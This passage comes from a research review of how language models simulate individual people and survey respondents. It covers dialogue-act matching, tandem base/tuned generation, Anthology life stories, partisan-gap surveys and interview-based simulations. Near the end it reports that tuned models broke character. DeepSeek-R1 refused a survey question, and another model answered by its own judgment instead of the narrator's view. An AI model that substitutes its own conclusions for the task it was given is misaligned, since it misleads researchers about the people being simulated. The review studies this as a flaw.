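A reply can sound human and still do the wrong thing in the conversation. To check for this, Kang and colleagues looked at dialogue acts, which are the things an utterance does, such as requesting, informing or thanking. A classifier labelled each simulated turn in MultiWOZ, and the team compared how often each act, and each sequence of two or three acts, occurred in the human and simulated versions. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

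$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,R) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,R)}, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the human and simulated frequencies, $R$ is their average, and $D(P\,\|\,R)$ measures how far $R$ is from $P$. The result is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and larger values mean a worse match.

For sequences of three acts, base Qwen3-14B scored 0.331 and its tuned version 0.389. Qwen2.5 was the exception, as its tuned 14-billion-parameter version was closer to people than the base version on single acts (0.119 against 0.175) and about as close on sequences of three (0.321 against 0.325). The smaller tuned Qwen2.5 also beat its base version. The classifier matched the human annotators' labels exactly on only 88.6 per cent of real turns, so gaps of a few thousandths mean little. The test replaced only one turn at a time and kept the surrounding turns as people had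 written them, so it can't show whether a simulated speaker would sustain a conversation.

The travel-planning task in DialOp shows more clearly what goes wrong with tuned models. Each speaker has a private list of preferences, such as a budget or a dislike of certain food. In one example, the helper opened by asking how the other speaker was doing. The real person answered, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model wrote something similar. The tuned model wrote that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

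Over whole conversations, tuned models voiced an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per utterance, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for humans and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Some of the difference comes from how the preferences were counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an assistant-tuned model, identified them, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it found more in the tuned models' replies because those replies repeated the list's wording. Base models tended to paraphrase. But wording doesn't explain the example about outdoor seating, where the real person hadn't mentioned any preference at all.

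This is a serious fault in a simulated deliberator. If the prompt lists Ruth's convictions, a tuned model may have her announce all of them in her first answer, whether or not they bear on the question. A real person's views come out when something prompts them, and some never do. Unlike a list, her letters would show the model when she brings up a conviction.

### Letting a tuned model choose the reply

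Base models' output also has faults. It sometimes strays from the subject, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can stop reflecting what the speaker wants as the text gets longer. To address these faults, the team uses tandem generation, which uses both base and assistant-tuned models.

The base model writes several candidate replies, and the tuned model reads the conversation and chooses the candidate that fits best. In one version, the tuned model first writes a plan that sets out the speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions, then scores the candidates against it. In a simpler version, it checks the candidates in order against a list of criteria and takes the first that passes. In both versions, it has to copy its choice word for word, so all the wording comes from the base model.

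When Qwen3-14B chose among replies from base Mistral-24B, the divergence for sequences of three dialogue acts fell to 0.280, from 0.330 for Mistral alone. MAUVE rose from 0.67 to 0.87 on MultiWOZ, but fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on Reddit and from 0.59 to 0.57 on DialOp. When the same selector chose among replies from base Qwen3-14B, MAUVE on MultiWOZ fell from 0.71 to 0.40. On all five collections, the tandem had a lower Vendi score, which measures diversity, than the base model supplying its replies. This contradicts part of Kang and colleagues' claim that tandem models had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments.

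The dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) reports the same comparison of base and tuned models. It also uses a reduced form of the method, in which a tuned model rejects unsuitable life stories. The dissertation extends the technique but doesn't independently replicate the results.

A selector can impose its own values even though it can't write anything. Suppose Ruth would take a harsh line on a question half the time, the base model reproduces this exactly, and the selector always picks a mild reply when there is one. With eight candidates, the selector picks a harsh reply only if all eight are harsh, which happens with probability $0.5^8$, or 0.4 per cent. Even if Ruth would be harsh nine times out of ten, the simulated Ruth would be harsh only 43 per cent of the time ($0.9^8$).

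Selection is weaker at making the speaker say something unusual. With $N$ candidates, it can make a given reply at most $N$ times as likely as it is under the base model alone. So a selector can easily suppress an opinion the target person holds, but it can't make her say something the base model would never propose. Small preferences could add up over hundreds of turns, though, because each selected reply becomes part of the text that the base model continues.

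Kang and colleagues didn't test for this. They suggest that the selector could also filter out harmful content or enforce a community's standards, which may be sensible for a public forum but would be a mistake in a simulation meant to discover what Ruth thinks. A safer selector would check only whether a reply is relevant and consistent with what she has already said. Researchers could also give the pair questions that Ruth has answered and compare how often each opinion appears before and after selection.

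Models tend to know far more than the person they are imitating, so Kang and colleagues also propose having the supervisor estimate how likely someone of that background is to know a fact, then use that probability as the chance of accepting a reply that uses the fact. This kind of rule is better than always picking the best candidate, which can eliminate a whole class of replies, because it keeps some of each sort.

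### Has the model picked out one person?

MAUVE can't show that a model is imitating a particular person, because it pools all the speakers. Randomly reassigning a base model's 1,024 Reddit replies, so that a gardener's reply appeared under a chess player's name, would not change the pool or the score. The dialogue-act frequencies also pool the speakers.

Perplexity comes closer, since it measures how well a model predicts what this speaker actually said next, given what they had said before. But the earlier text also reveals the topic. In a Reddit thread about a video game, the game's vocabulary becomes more likely no matter who is speaking. The samples are also often tiny. The target person in that thread had written three short comments. In a WildChat example, the user had typed only a greeting and a question about which version of ChatGPT was replying, which isn't enough for anyone to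 identify an individual. Some later studies supply hundreds of interview answers.

Kang and colleagues do not run the obvious control, which is to replace the target person's earlier remarks with someone else's and see whether the prediction gets worse. Their results therefore support the claim that base models produce realistic replies, but not the claim that a short sample of a person's words makes the model reply like that particular person.

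Such a swap can also mislead. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested it with a small assistant-tuned model, to which they attached a trained component that compresses a user's history. The model had to assign a news article to one of 15 categories after reading six articles from the user's history:

| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
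| Assembled from other users' articles, with matching categories | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a person's history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 percentage points, but most of that loss disappeared when the replacement covered similar subjects. The random swap is therefore not strong evidence that the model was using the person's identity. For users whose data had not been part of the training, their own history gave an advantage of 0.65 points over a similar user's, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Subject matter is more important in sorting news than in reproducing someone's arguments, so the proportions may not apply to a simulated judge, but testing one would still require a well-matched replacement.

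For Ruth, the replacement could be another retired Ohio judge writing at the same length about elections. Let $y$ be a passage by Ruth that appears nowhere in the prompt or the training data. A useful quantity is

$$G = \text{NLL}(y \mid \text{other judge's text}) - \text{NLL}(y \mid \text{Ruth's text}),$$

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the expression inside the exponential in the perplexity formula. If $G$ were positive on average over many passages, Ruth's text would be telling the model something about her beyond her subject and profession. Much of that could still be word choice, so the same swap should also be run on decisions: which samples better predict how she answered a question she has already considered?

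Studies that have given models samples of real people's writing and measured the resemblance have mostly used tuned models, and their results are discouraging. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six tuned models five samples from each of 400 ordinary writers, along with a summary of the text to produce. They then used a classifier to judge whether the output and the real text had the same author. The classifier matched GPT-4o's imitations of blog posts to the real author 19 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the model had seen no samples. For emails, the figures were 96 and 85 per cent. The email test is therefore a poor measure of imitation, since the model usually passed it without having seen the author's writing. Raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

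In *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), a tuned model imitated 50 bloggers, and a program trained to recognise authors scored how similar the imitations were to real posts. Their average similarity was 0.497 to posts by the intended blogger and 0.459 to posts by other bloggers, so they were slightly closer to the right person. But posts by two different human bloggers had an average similarity of 0.626, so the model's own style outweighed the differences between bloggers.

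A model can score as highly similar to an author by copying the author's sentences. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six tuned models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from three reviews each. Five models passed a same-author threshold at most 3 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5 per cent of the time, but it had copied around 700 sentences exactly from the samples. Different reviews by the same real people shared only 58 sentences. A simulation that copied Ruth's sentences would likewise sound like her, but this wouldn't show that it could reason as she does about anything new.

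These studies don't show whether base models would do better with the same samples, but there are reasons to expect they would. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the model that came closest overall to human style in English was a base version of Llama 3.1. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), models fine-tuned to play the user in a conversation with an assistant generally did better when they started from a base model than from a tuned one, especially in human-like style and in ending conversations at the right point. Neither result concerns imitating a named individual.

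### Where tuned models predict people better

A much larger comparison seems at first to favour tuned models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models had to predict how a group's answers were distributed. The score for a question is essentially

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

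where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ gives every option the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If people split 80 to 20 and a model predicts 70 to 30, the model is off by 10 points and an even split by 30, so the score is 67. (To keep the scores stable, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.)

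The assistant-tuned Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, tuned versions generally beat their base counterparts.

Whether base or assistant-tuned models did better depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning helped by as much as 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question. On more divided questions, base models did better.

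Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. They estimate that tuning directly improved the score by 6.46 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, but also worsened it by 1.74 points by making the predictions too concentrated on a few answers.

However, the two kinds of model did slightly different tasks. For base models, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each option as the next piece of text, which is closer to answering the poll itself. They asked tuned models to estimate the poll's results by stating a percentage for each option, because this worked much better. A model can estimate a poll well without being able to argue like any of the respondents, so these results don't really conflict with the Berkeley ones.

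The crossover at 0.8 doesn't transfer directly to individuals either. A divided population contains many people who are each quite certain. A base model can match the population by spreading its probability over many authors, but exemplars are supposed to remove that spread. If Ruth firmly opposes electing judges, a simulation of her should nearly always oppose it, however divided the public is.

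In *SIMBENCH*, letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering lowered its score slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, and having GPT-4.1 reason step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suspect that this kind of reasoning is more rational than the rules of thumb people use. The samples for a simulated Ruth should therefore include passages where she works something out, with whatever shortcuts she takes, as well as her polished conclusions.

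## Life stories as context: Anthology and its interview-length successor

Most people leave no letters or transcripts that a researcher could put in a prompt, but a base model can write a backstory to use instead. Researchers at Berkeley have had base models write tens of thousands of life stories and used the stories to rerun opinion surveys. The results show whether a life story moves a base model's answers in the right direction, whether a longer story works better, and what goes wrong when a base model describes one person at length. Because the narrators don't exist, the surveys can't test whether a model answers as a particular real person would.

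### Inventing narrators and matching them to respondents

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Anthology. They used davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, to generate about 10,000 life stories. The prompt began "Tell me about yourself" and asked the narrator's age, where they grew up, what events had formed them and what they enjoyed. The team kept the wording simple because academic language tends to produce highly educated narrators.

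One narrator, now in their sixties, remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent their allowance on long-stemmed roses at 29 cents each. The narrator would rather have had bread and milk but didn't dare protest. A questionnaire could record the poverty, but not the roses or the narrator's fear of protesting. In the mixture formula, such details make some authors more probable and others less, and they can distinguish authors by traits nobody asked about, such as temperament.

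To use the stories in a survey, the researchers had to match each narrator to a respondent, but many stories don't mention income or education. They first used GPT-4o, an assistant-tuned model, to find explicit statements of age, income and education in each story. For other traits, and wherever GPT-4o found nothing, they placed the story before a multiple-choice question about the trait and sampled 40 answers from Llama 3. If 30 of the 40 answers were "female", they assigned the narrator a 0.75 probability of being female.

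The match between a respondent $h$ and a narrator $v$ then has the weight

$$w(h, v) = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{vl} = t_{hl}),$$

where $k$ is the number of traits, $t_{hl}$ is the respondent's $l$-th trait, and $P(d_{vl} = t_{hl})$ is the estimated probability that the narrator shares it. Suppose Ruth Alder, the fictional retired judge, had answered the survey, and the pool held two narrators with these invented probabilities:

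| Narrator | 65 or over | Female | Postgraduate degree | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Narrator B is selected, even though narrator A is more likely to match on two of the three traits. An estimated probability of zero for any one trait rules a narrator out, and with 40 samples, a zero can occur by chance. A trait with a true probability of 5 per cent will be missing from all 40 answers about 13 per cent of the time.

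The team tried two ways of assigning narrators. Greedy matching gives every respondent the narrator with the highest weight, even if several respondents share one. Maximum-weight matching maximizes the total weight while using each narrator at most once. Suppose a second respondent has a weight of 0.20 with B and 0.02 with A. Greedy matching gives B to both respondents. Maximum-weight matching gives B to the second respondent and A to Ruth, because 0.18 + 0.20 is more than the 0.21 + 0.02 from the reverse assignment.

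So the life story used in place of Ruth's can depend on who else took the survey. This is harmless when estimating public opinion but would be absurd when simulating Ruth. But greedy matching, as Kang notes in *User Simulation via Language Models*, makes survey estimates more variable because several respondents may share one narrator.

Finally, the researchers added the respondent's own demographic traits after the story and asked the survey questions one at a time, keeping the earlier answers in the prompt. The prompt therefore contained the same kind of facts as a short format, along with a life story.

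### How much the stories added

The team reran parts of three Pew Research Center surveys: eight questions on food from 2018, seven on social and political change from July 2021, and six on artificial intelligence from November 2021. They used the answers of about 2,500 respondents to each survey. The first measure was the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers, averaged over the questions.

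The second measure, which the team calls consistency, concerns how answers go together. People who expect genetically modified food to damage the environment might also expect it to damage health. A simulation could get the share of each answer right and still lose that connection. So the researchers computed the correlation between every pair of questions, once for the human respondents ($\Sigma_H$) and once for the narrators ($\Sigma_V$), and measured how far apart the two tables were:

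$$d_{\text{cov}} = \lVert \Sigma_V - \Sigma_H \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left(\Sigma_{V,ij} - \Sigma_{H,ij}\right)^2}.$$

If the answers to a survey's two questions correlate at 0.6 among people but 0.2 among narrators, the distance is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, or about 0.57. A lower distance is better. The name is a little misleading, because the measure describes a pattern across a population and doesn't test whether any one narrator remains the same person.

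These are the Wasserstein distances for the two short formats and for the life stories with greedy matching, all on base models. For the last row, the team repeatedly split the human respondents into two random halves and compared them.

| Model and prompt | Food | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, questionnaire | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3-70B, first-person sketch | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
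| Llama-3-70B, life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, questionnaire | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, first-person sketch | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

On Llama, the life stories came closest in all three surveys, with distances 3 to 10 per cent below those of the better short format. On Mixtral, the first-person sketch did better on politics and AI, which contradicts Moon and colleagues' claim that Anthology outperformed the other methods on every metric. The gains in consistency were even smaller, never more than 6 per cent over the better short format on Llama.

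The paper's abstract reports much larger gains, of up to 18 per cent in matching human answers and 27 per cent in consistency, but these come from a different comparison, between greedy matching and random assignment of narrators on the food survey with Llama. The Wasserstein distance was 0.227 with greedy matching and 0.270 with random assignment, and the consistency distances were 1.070 and 1.362. The abstract's percentages are each difference divided by the smaller number. Measured as reductions from the random result, the gains are 16 and 21 per cent. On Mixtral, random assignment gave slightly better consistency (0.814, against 0.851 for greedy matching).

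With random assignment, the prompt listed the respondent's true traits after a story whose narrator might be forty years younger. Llama's distance of 0.270 was worse than with either short format, so a mismatched life story was worse than no story. A base model evidently draws on the narrative even when a list of traits at the end contradicts it. This is encouraging for anyone who has the target person's true life story, but it also means that invented details in a backstory can pull the answers away from that person.

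The stories helped much less on assistant-tuned models. On the food survey, the tuned version of Llama-3-70B had a distance of 0.413 with the same stories, compared with 0.227 for the base version. GPT-3.5 did better with the plain sketch (0.414) than with life stories (0.443). Being a base model wasn't enough on its own, since Llama-3-8B, a much smaller base model, scored 0.416, no better than the tuned 70B model.

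The team also had a tuned version of Mixtral write stories to match a respondent's traits, because base models sometimes wrote stories that contradicted them. One of these stories describes a 65-year-old retired academic who is grateful for his blessings and enjoys hiking, photography and his grandchildren, but it has no detail as specific as the roses. When base Mixtral answered the surveys, the matched stories gave lower distances than the freely written ones on all three, but with Llama they gave higher distances on all three. A good score on these surveys therefore doesn't require a vivid individual, and an average person with the right traits may often be enough.

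### Ten interview answers and a critic

Anthology's stories were short, averaging about 473 tokens (the text fragments a model works with). In *Deep Binding*, the source of the party-hostility results described earlier, Kang and colleagues argue that a longer story should establish the narrator's identity more firmly. They draw on the psychologist Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity, in which people make sense of themselves through an evolving life story. A single request didn't reliably produce long stories, so they had base models complete an interview.

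Anthology's successor uses ten questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history study. The narrator first tells their life story, from childhood onward, then describes a crossroads where their choice affected who they became. Later questions cover friends, the neighbourhood, recent changes in routine, politics, race, health, vaccination and mental health. A base model answers each question after reading all the earlier questions and answers. Three base models wrote about 41,000 interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens each.

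The narrators can be blunt. One hates the government, thinks Reagan was a devil and Carter was worse, and votes in every election but believes voting makes no difference. When the team asked an assistant-tuned model for a Democrat's life story, it produced Alex Rivera, a Seattle-born software engineer who runs half-marathons, mentors at a coding bootcamp and plays in an indie band. Tuned models tended to write about young professionals like Alex whatever demographic the researchers requested.

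Base models instead lose track of who is speaking. Kang and colleagues describe a typical contradiction, in which a narrator grows up in California but later works in another state and claims to have always lived there. Base models can also switch from the interview to unrelated text. One reply to the request for a life story turned into recording credits that thanked a website for its hurdy-gurdy sounds, and another turned into web-page code. In the mixture formula, such text is evidence that the author is no longer the narrator, and this evidence affects every later answer.

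To catch these faults, the team used Gemini 2.0, an assistant-tuned model, as a critic. It checked each answer before the interview continued, and if it found a fault, the base model wrote a new answer. The critic did not reject answers for the opinions they expressed, and it accepted rambling answers as long as they were relevant to the question. It is therefore less likely to impose its own values than the selectors in tandem generation, which pick the answer they prefer from several candidates.

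The six critic prompts that Kang and colleagues print don't check whether an answer contradicts an earlier one, although they write that the critic rejects factual inconsistencies. The prompts check only for comments by other people, computer code, recording notes, new questions, irrelevant answers, and answers in the third person or by something non-human. In one of their published examples, a songwriter born in India later refers to "white men like myself". He also writes that he lives in New Jersey "as mentioned earlier", though he hadn't mentioned it.

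A simulated deliberation would need a stricter check, since it may run to hundreds of answers and these slips appeared within ten. But the check should cover only facts, such as Ruth's birthplace, because a change in her opinions may mean an argument has persuaded her.

### Which part of the method helped

Kang and colleagues had Mistral-Small answer a survey about how partisans think the other party sees them, and varied the number of stories, their length and the use of the critic. Increasing the pool from 2,500 stories to 41,000 brought the answers closer to people's, mainly for Democrats. A larger pool makes a close match easier to find, especially for people like Ruth. Only 7.7 per cent of Anthology's narrators were 65 or over, compared with 22.7 per cent of American adults. If age, sex and education were independent, which is only roughly true, Anthology's 10,000 stories would include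 about 60 women of that age with postgraduate degrees, and the newer pool would include nearly 700.

The team varied the length of the stories by using one, two, five or all ten interview questions, which gave averages of 598, 887, 1,481 and 2,107 words. Longer stories produced smaller distances, but they also covered more subjects. The question about political views is sixth on the list, so if the team kept to that order, only the ten-question interviews included it. The survey was about political parties, so some of the improvement could have come from that one answer.

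There is some evidence that the benefit doesn't come only from the interviews' subject matter. The team also reran the earlier Pew surveys on food and on AI, and none of the ten interview questions mentions AI. Qwen2.5-72B had a distance of 0.019 with the long interviews and 0.057 with Anthology's stories on the AI survey, and 0.047 and 0.083 on the food survey. But the interviews also came from a larger pool and had passed the critic, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length either. A cleaner test would hold the number of words constant and change only what the narrator talks about.

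Filtering with the critic reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that a story should describe one consistent individual. That may be right, but they compare only the whole filter with no filter, and the printed prompts mostly target stray text such as code and other people's comments. Removing that text could account for much of the gain.

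### Answering as a member or as outsiders imagine one

A model can answer for a Republican by drawing on what Republicans write, or on what other people write about Republicans. Both sources lead to similar answers on many questions, so an ordinary opinion survey can't show which one the model is using. Kang and colleagues call the first case deep binding and the second shallow binding. They tested for the difference with questions about party members that the members and outsiders answer differently.

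One set came from a 2021 survey of 1,536 partisans by Braley and colleagues. It asked people whether they would support six ways of undermining democracy to benefit their party, such as ignoring rulings by the other side's judges, closing polling stations in towns that favor the other party, or using violence to block laws. It also asked whether most members of the other party would support the same acts. People expected far more support for these acts from their opponents than the opponents admitted to, and this difference is the subversion gap. If a model portrays Republicans as Democrats imagine them, its simulated Republicans will express the support that Democrats expect, and the gap will shrink.

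Another set came from Moore-Berg and colleagues' 2018 survey of 1,053 partisans. Respondents rated how warmly they felt toward each party and guessed how members of the other party had answered. Here too, people tend to overestimate how much their opponents dislike them. Kang and colleagues call the difference between the guesses and the actual ratings the meta-perception gap.

The next table shows results for these two surveys and for the hostility survey, in which partisans rated both parties' character. In each cell, the first number is the gap with Anthology's stories and the second is the gap with the long interviews. All five models are base models.

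| Model | Hostility, Democrats | Hostility, Republicans | Subversion, Democrats | Subversion, Republicans | Meta-perception, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 1.63 | 1.61 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.07 | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 1.32 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.71 / 1.26 | 0.60 / 1.32 | 0.30 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.21 | 1.12 / 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 1.02 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.72 / 1.01 |
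| Qwen2-72B | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.23 / 0.37 | 2.13 / 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 1.06 |

The long interviews came closer to the human gap than the shorter stories did in 19 of the 25 comparisons. They were less accurate on hostility toward Democrats with both Qwen models, and much less accurate on Republican subversion with Mixtral and Qwen2.5. With Mistral-Small, the Republican subversion gaps were almost identical. With Qwen2, both kinds of story made the meta-perception gap far too large, and the longer kind was worse. The clearest success was with Llama on meta-perception, where all three short formats had produced a gap in the wrong direction and either kind of life story reversed it.

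The long interviews sometimes had higher Wasserstein distances, and so did worse, than much simpler prompts. For Republican subversion on Llama, their distance was 0.164, while a plain questionnaire's was 0.152. On Mixtral, the second-person portrait's distance was 0.163 and the interviews' was 0.173. For Republican meta-perception on Qwen2.5, a first-person sketch of a few lines came within 0.001 of an interview of about 2,000 words. On the hostility survey, Anthology's distance for Republicans on Qwen2.5 was 0.083 and the interviews' was 0.140, although Kang and colleagues write that the interviews had the lowest distance everywhere on that survey.

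Every model also understated how hostile partisans are. Mixtral came closest, reaching about four fifths of the human gap, while Llama reached less than half of it for Democrats. One reason may be that the matching uses a narrator's party but not how strongly the narrator identifies with it. The songwriter from India, one of the team's published examples of a Democrat, describes himself as a moderate who despises both extremes. The matching could easily have assigned his story to a committed activist of the same age and income.

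Long life stories are a better default than a list of traits for questions about how groups see each other. The case for calling the result deep binding is weaker, because a model can reproduce the average gap between members' and outsiders' answers without any narrator sounding like a genuine member, and several of the model's gaps are much smaller than the human ones.

### Why GPT-4o's narrators were too much alike

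Kang and colleagues compared their method with other researchers' method for interviews with real people. For the latter, they gave GPT-4o the same invented interviews. GPT-4o first took notes on each narrator as an expert political scientist might. Then, for every survey question, it described the kind of person who would choose each option, reasoned about which option the narrator would choose, and predicted one answer.

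On average hostility GPT-4o did better than any of the base models, with gaps of 1.26 for Democrats and 1.49 for Republicans. It was also close on Democratic subversion, with 0.46 against the human 0.45. But its narrators barely differed from one another. The measure that reveals this is Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of answers within the groups:

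$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

For hostility toward Democrats, $d$ was 2.21 among people and 3.63 for GPT-4o. Dividing each gap by its $d$ gives a spread of 0.74 for people and 0.35 for GPT-4o. For Democratic subversion, GPT-4o's spread was also about half the human one. The base models did not show this narrowing on the hostility survey. By the same calculation, Mixtral's spread with the long interviews was 0.93, somewhat wider than people's. GPT-4o also rarely chose extreme options such as "a lot more moral", which an appreciable number of real partisans choose.

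The method itself explains much of the uniformity. If the stories of 100 narrators each suggest a 70 per cent chance of answering "somewhat more moral" and a 30 per cent chance of answering "a lot more moral", a method that predicts the most likely answer assigns "somewhat" to all 100. A base model that samples its answers gives a split of roughly 70 to 30, as in the population. GPT-4o's training may also increase the uniformity, but this comparison changed both the model and the procedure, so it can't show by how much.

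The method that does worse at matching a population could do better at predicting a single person. In the same example, always predicting "somewhat" would be right for 70 per cent of individuals, while random sampling would be right for only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). GPT-4o's failure to vary is a good reason not to use this method to simulate an electorate, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would predict Ruth badly.

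GPT-4o's results on meta-perception are more worrying. The gap for Republicans was 0.41 instead of 1.18, and the gap for Democrats had the wrong sign. Other tuned models broke character. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, refused to answer a survey question about closing polling stations, on the grounds that answering would legitimise voter suppression. Another chat model chose "never" because it judged the practice unfair, without referring to the narrator's views. A model that does this in a simulated deliberation presents its own conclusions as those of the person it is simulating.

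### If the life story belonged to a real person

Kang and colleagues say they do not claim that a backstory lets a model simulate a real individual. They tested only multiple-choice questions and describe persona drift as an unsolved problem. Their measures could not have supported that claim because, like MAUVE, they pool all the speakers, so swapping the complete answers of two Republican narrators would have left every score unchanged.

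When a life story comes from a real person, the model can be wrong about things the story leaves out. Ruth has a view on the death penalty even if she never mentions it, and the model would have to infer it from what she did say.

Using Ruth's own account would remove the matching step, since nobody would need to estimate her age from 40 samples or find her a stand-in. The nearest narrator in the pool would be a poor substitute. That narrator might share her age, sex and education but would have a different childhood and different grievances, and Anthology's random assignments suggest that the model would use those details.

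The critic's role would also change, because a researcher can't resample a person's faulty answer as they can a base model's. People misremember dates and hold inconsistent views. A filter that removed such passages from Ruth's interview would make her seem more coherent than she is, and might remove the best evidence of how she handles conflicts between her beliefs. It would be better to ask her about the contradiction and keep both the question and her reply.

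The swap test proposed for Ruth's writing would also work for her life story, which would be replaced with the story of another retired woman judge from Ohio. Neither Berkeley study ran such a test. Anthology's random matching comes closest, but it replaced narrators who had the right traits with ones who often had the wrong traits, so it shows only that a story should come from the right sort of person.

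The interview questions would need to change too. Most of the ten are about what happened to the narrator or what the narrator thinks. Only the crossroads question asks for the full story of a decision. A model meant to deliberate the way Ruth does would need many more answers of that kind, covering which options she considered, what nearly changed her mind, and why it didn't.

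## Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people: simulating real individuals

The life stories in the Berkeley studies didn't describe real people, so there was no one to check a simulated answer against. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for roughly two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model and compared its answers to survey questions with the participants' own answers.

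The 2024 version reported that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. In 2026 the team reran the analysis with a newer model, corrected several mistakes and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The revision makes the meaning of the 85 per cent much clearer.

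Both versions used assistant-tuned models, GPT-4o in 2024 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Since collecting the data, three of the authors have founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and two others have a stake in it or a similar company. However, the authors registered their main tests in advance and report several results that count against the method.

### How the interviews worked

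To interview so many people in the same way, the team built an AI interviewer. A text-to-speech model read each scripted question aloud, and a second model transcribed the reply. GPT-4o then either generated a follow-up question or moved on, within the researchers' time limit for that question. Its input included short notes on what the person had said so far and the last 5,000 characters of the transcript. For instance, if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the follow-up could be about which trails they had liked.

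The interview script was a shortened version of the American Voices Project's, which was also the source of the ten questions for the Berkeley life stories. Park and colleagues chose it because outsiders had written it, so nobody could have tailored it to the tests that followed. It had 99 questions, and the interviewer added about 82 follow-ups per person. Each participant's replies totaled 6,491 words on average. One participant grew up in a town with more cows than people, had an untreated head injury as a child, spent most of high school deeply depressed, and felt understood by Pink Floyd's album *The Wall*.

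This longer script adds topics such as work, money and religion, but it still leaves little time for how people reach conclusions. It allows less than seven minutes of the two hours for this: 235 seconds for the crossroads question, 50 for whether the person made a conscious choice there, and 115 for recent changes in their political views.

### What the model had to predict

After the interview, participants answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and opinions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

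The researchers excluded 27 of the 177 GSS questions from the scoring because they nearly repeated an interview question, such as whether the participant's mother had worked. Including them would have raised the score for interviews from 69.4 to 72.4 per cent.

Each prompt contained up to four questions, information about one participant, and an instruction to answer as that person would. Claude returned only the options it chose. The information took one of five forms: a few demographic facts, a short self-description, the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both the transcript and those survey answers. Claude never saw a participant's answer to a question it was predicting.

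A base model would continue the transcript, with the interviewer asking a GSS question and the participant replying, whereas Claude treated the transcript as evidence and predicted a reply. Park and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of model, so their study doesn't show whether a base model would predict these people better or worse. Earlier results are mixed. Tuned models generally did better in *SIMBENCH*, except on questions that divided people, while in the Berkeley comparison base models wrote more like people.

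A fair comparison would use the base and tuned versions of the same open-weight model and score the base model's most probable answer rather than a sampled one.

### Two ways of scoring the same answers

Given a participant's interview, Claude chose the participant's own answer to 69.4 per cent of the questions. For comparison, always choosing the most common answer in the sample, which requires no information about the individual, is right 59.3 per cent of the time. When asked again, participants repeated their own first answer 79.5 per cent of the time (their test-retest agreement).

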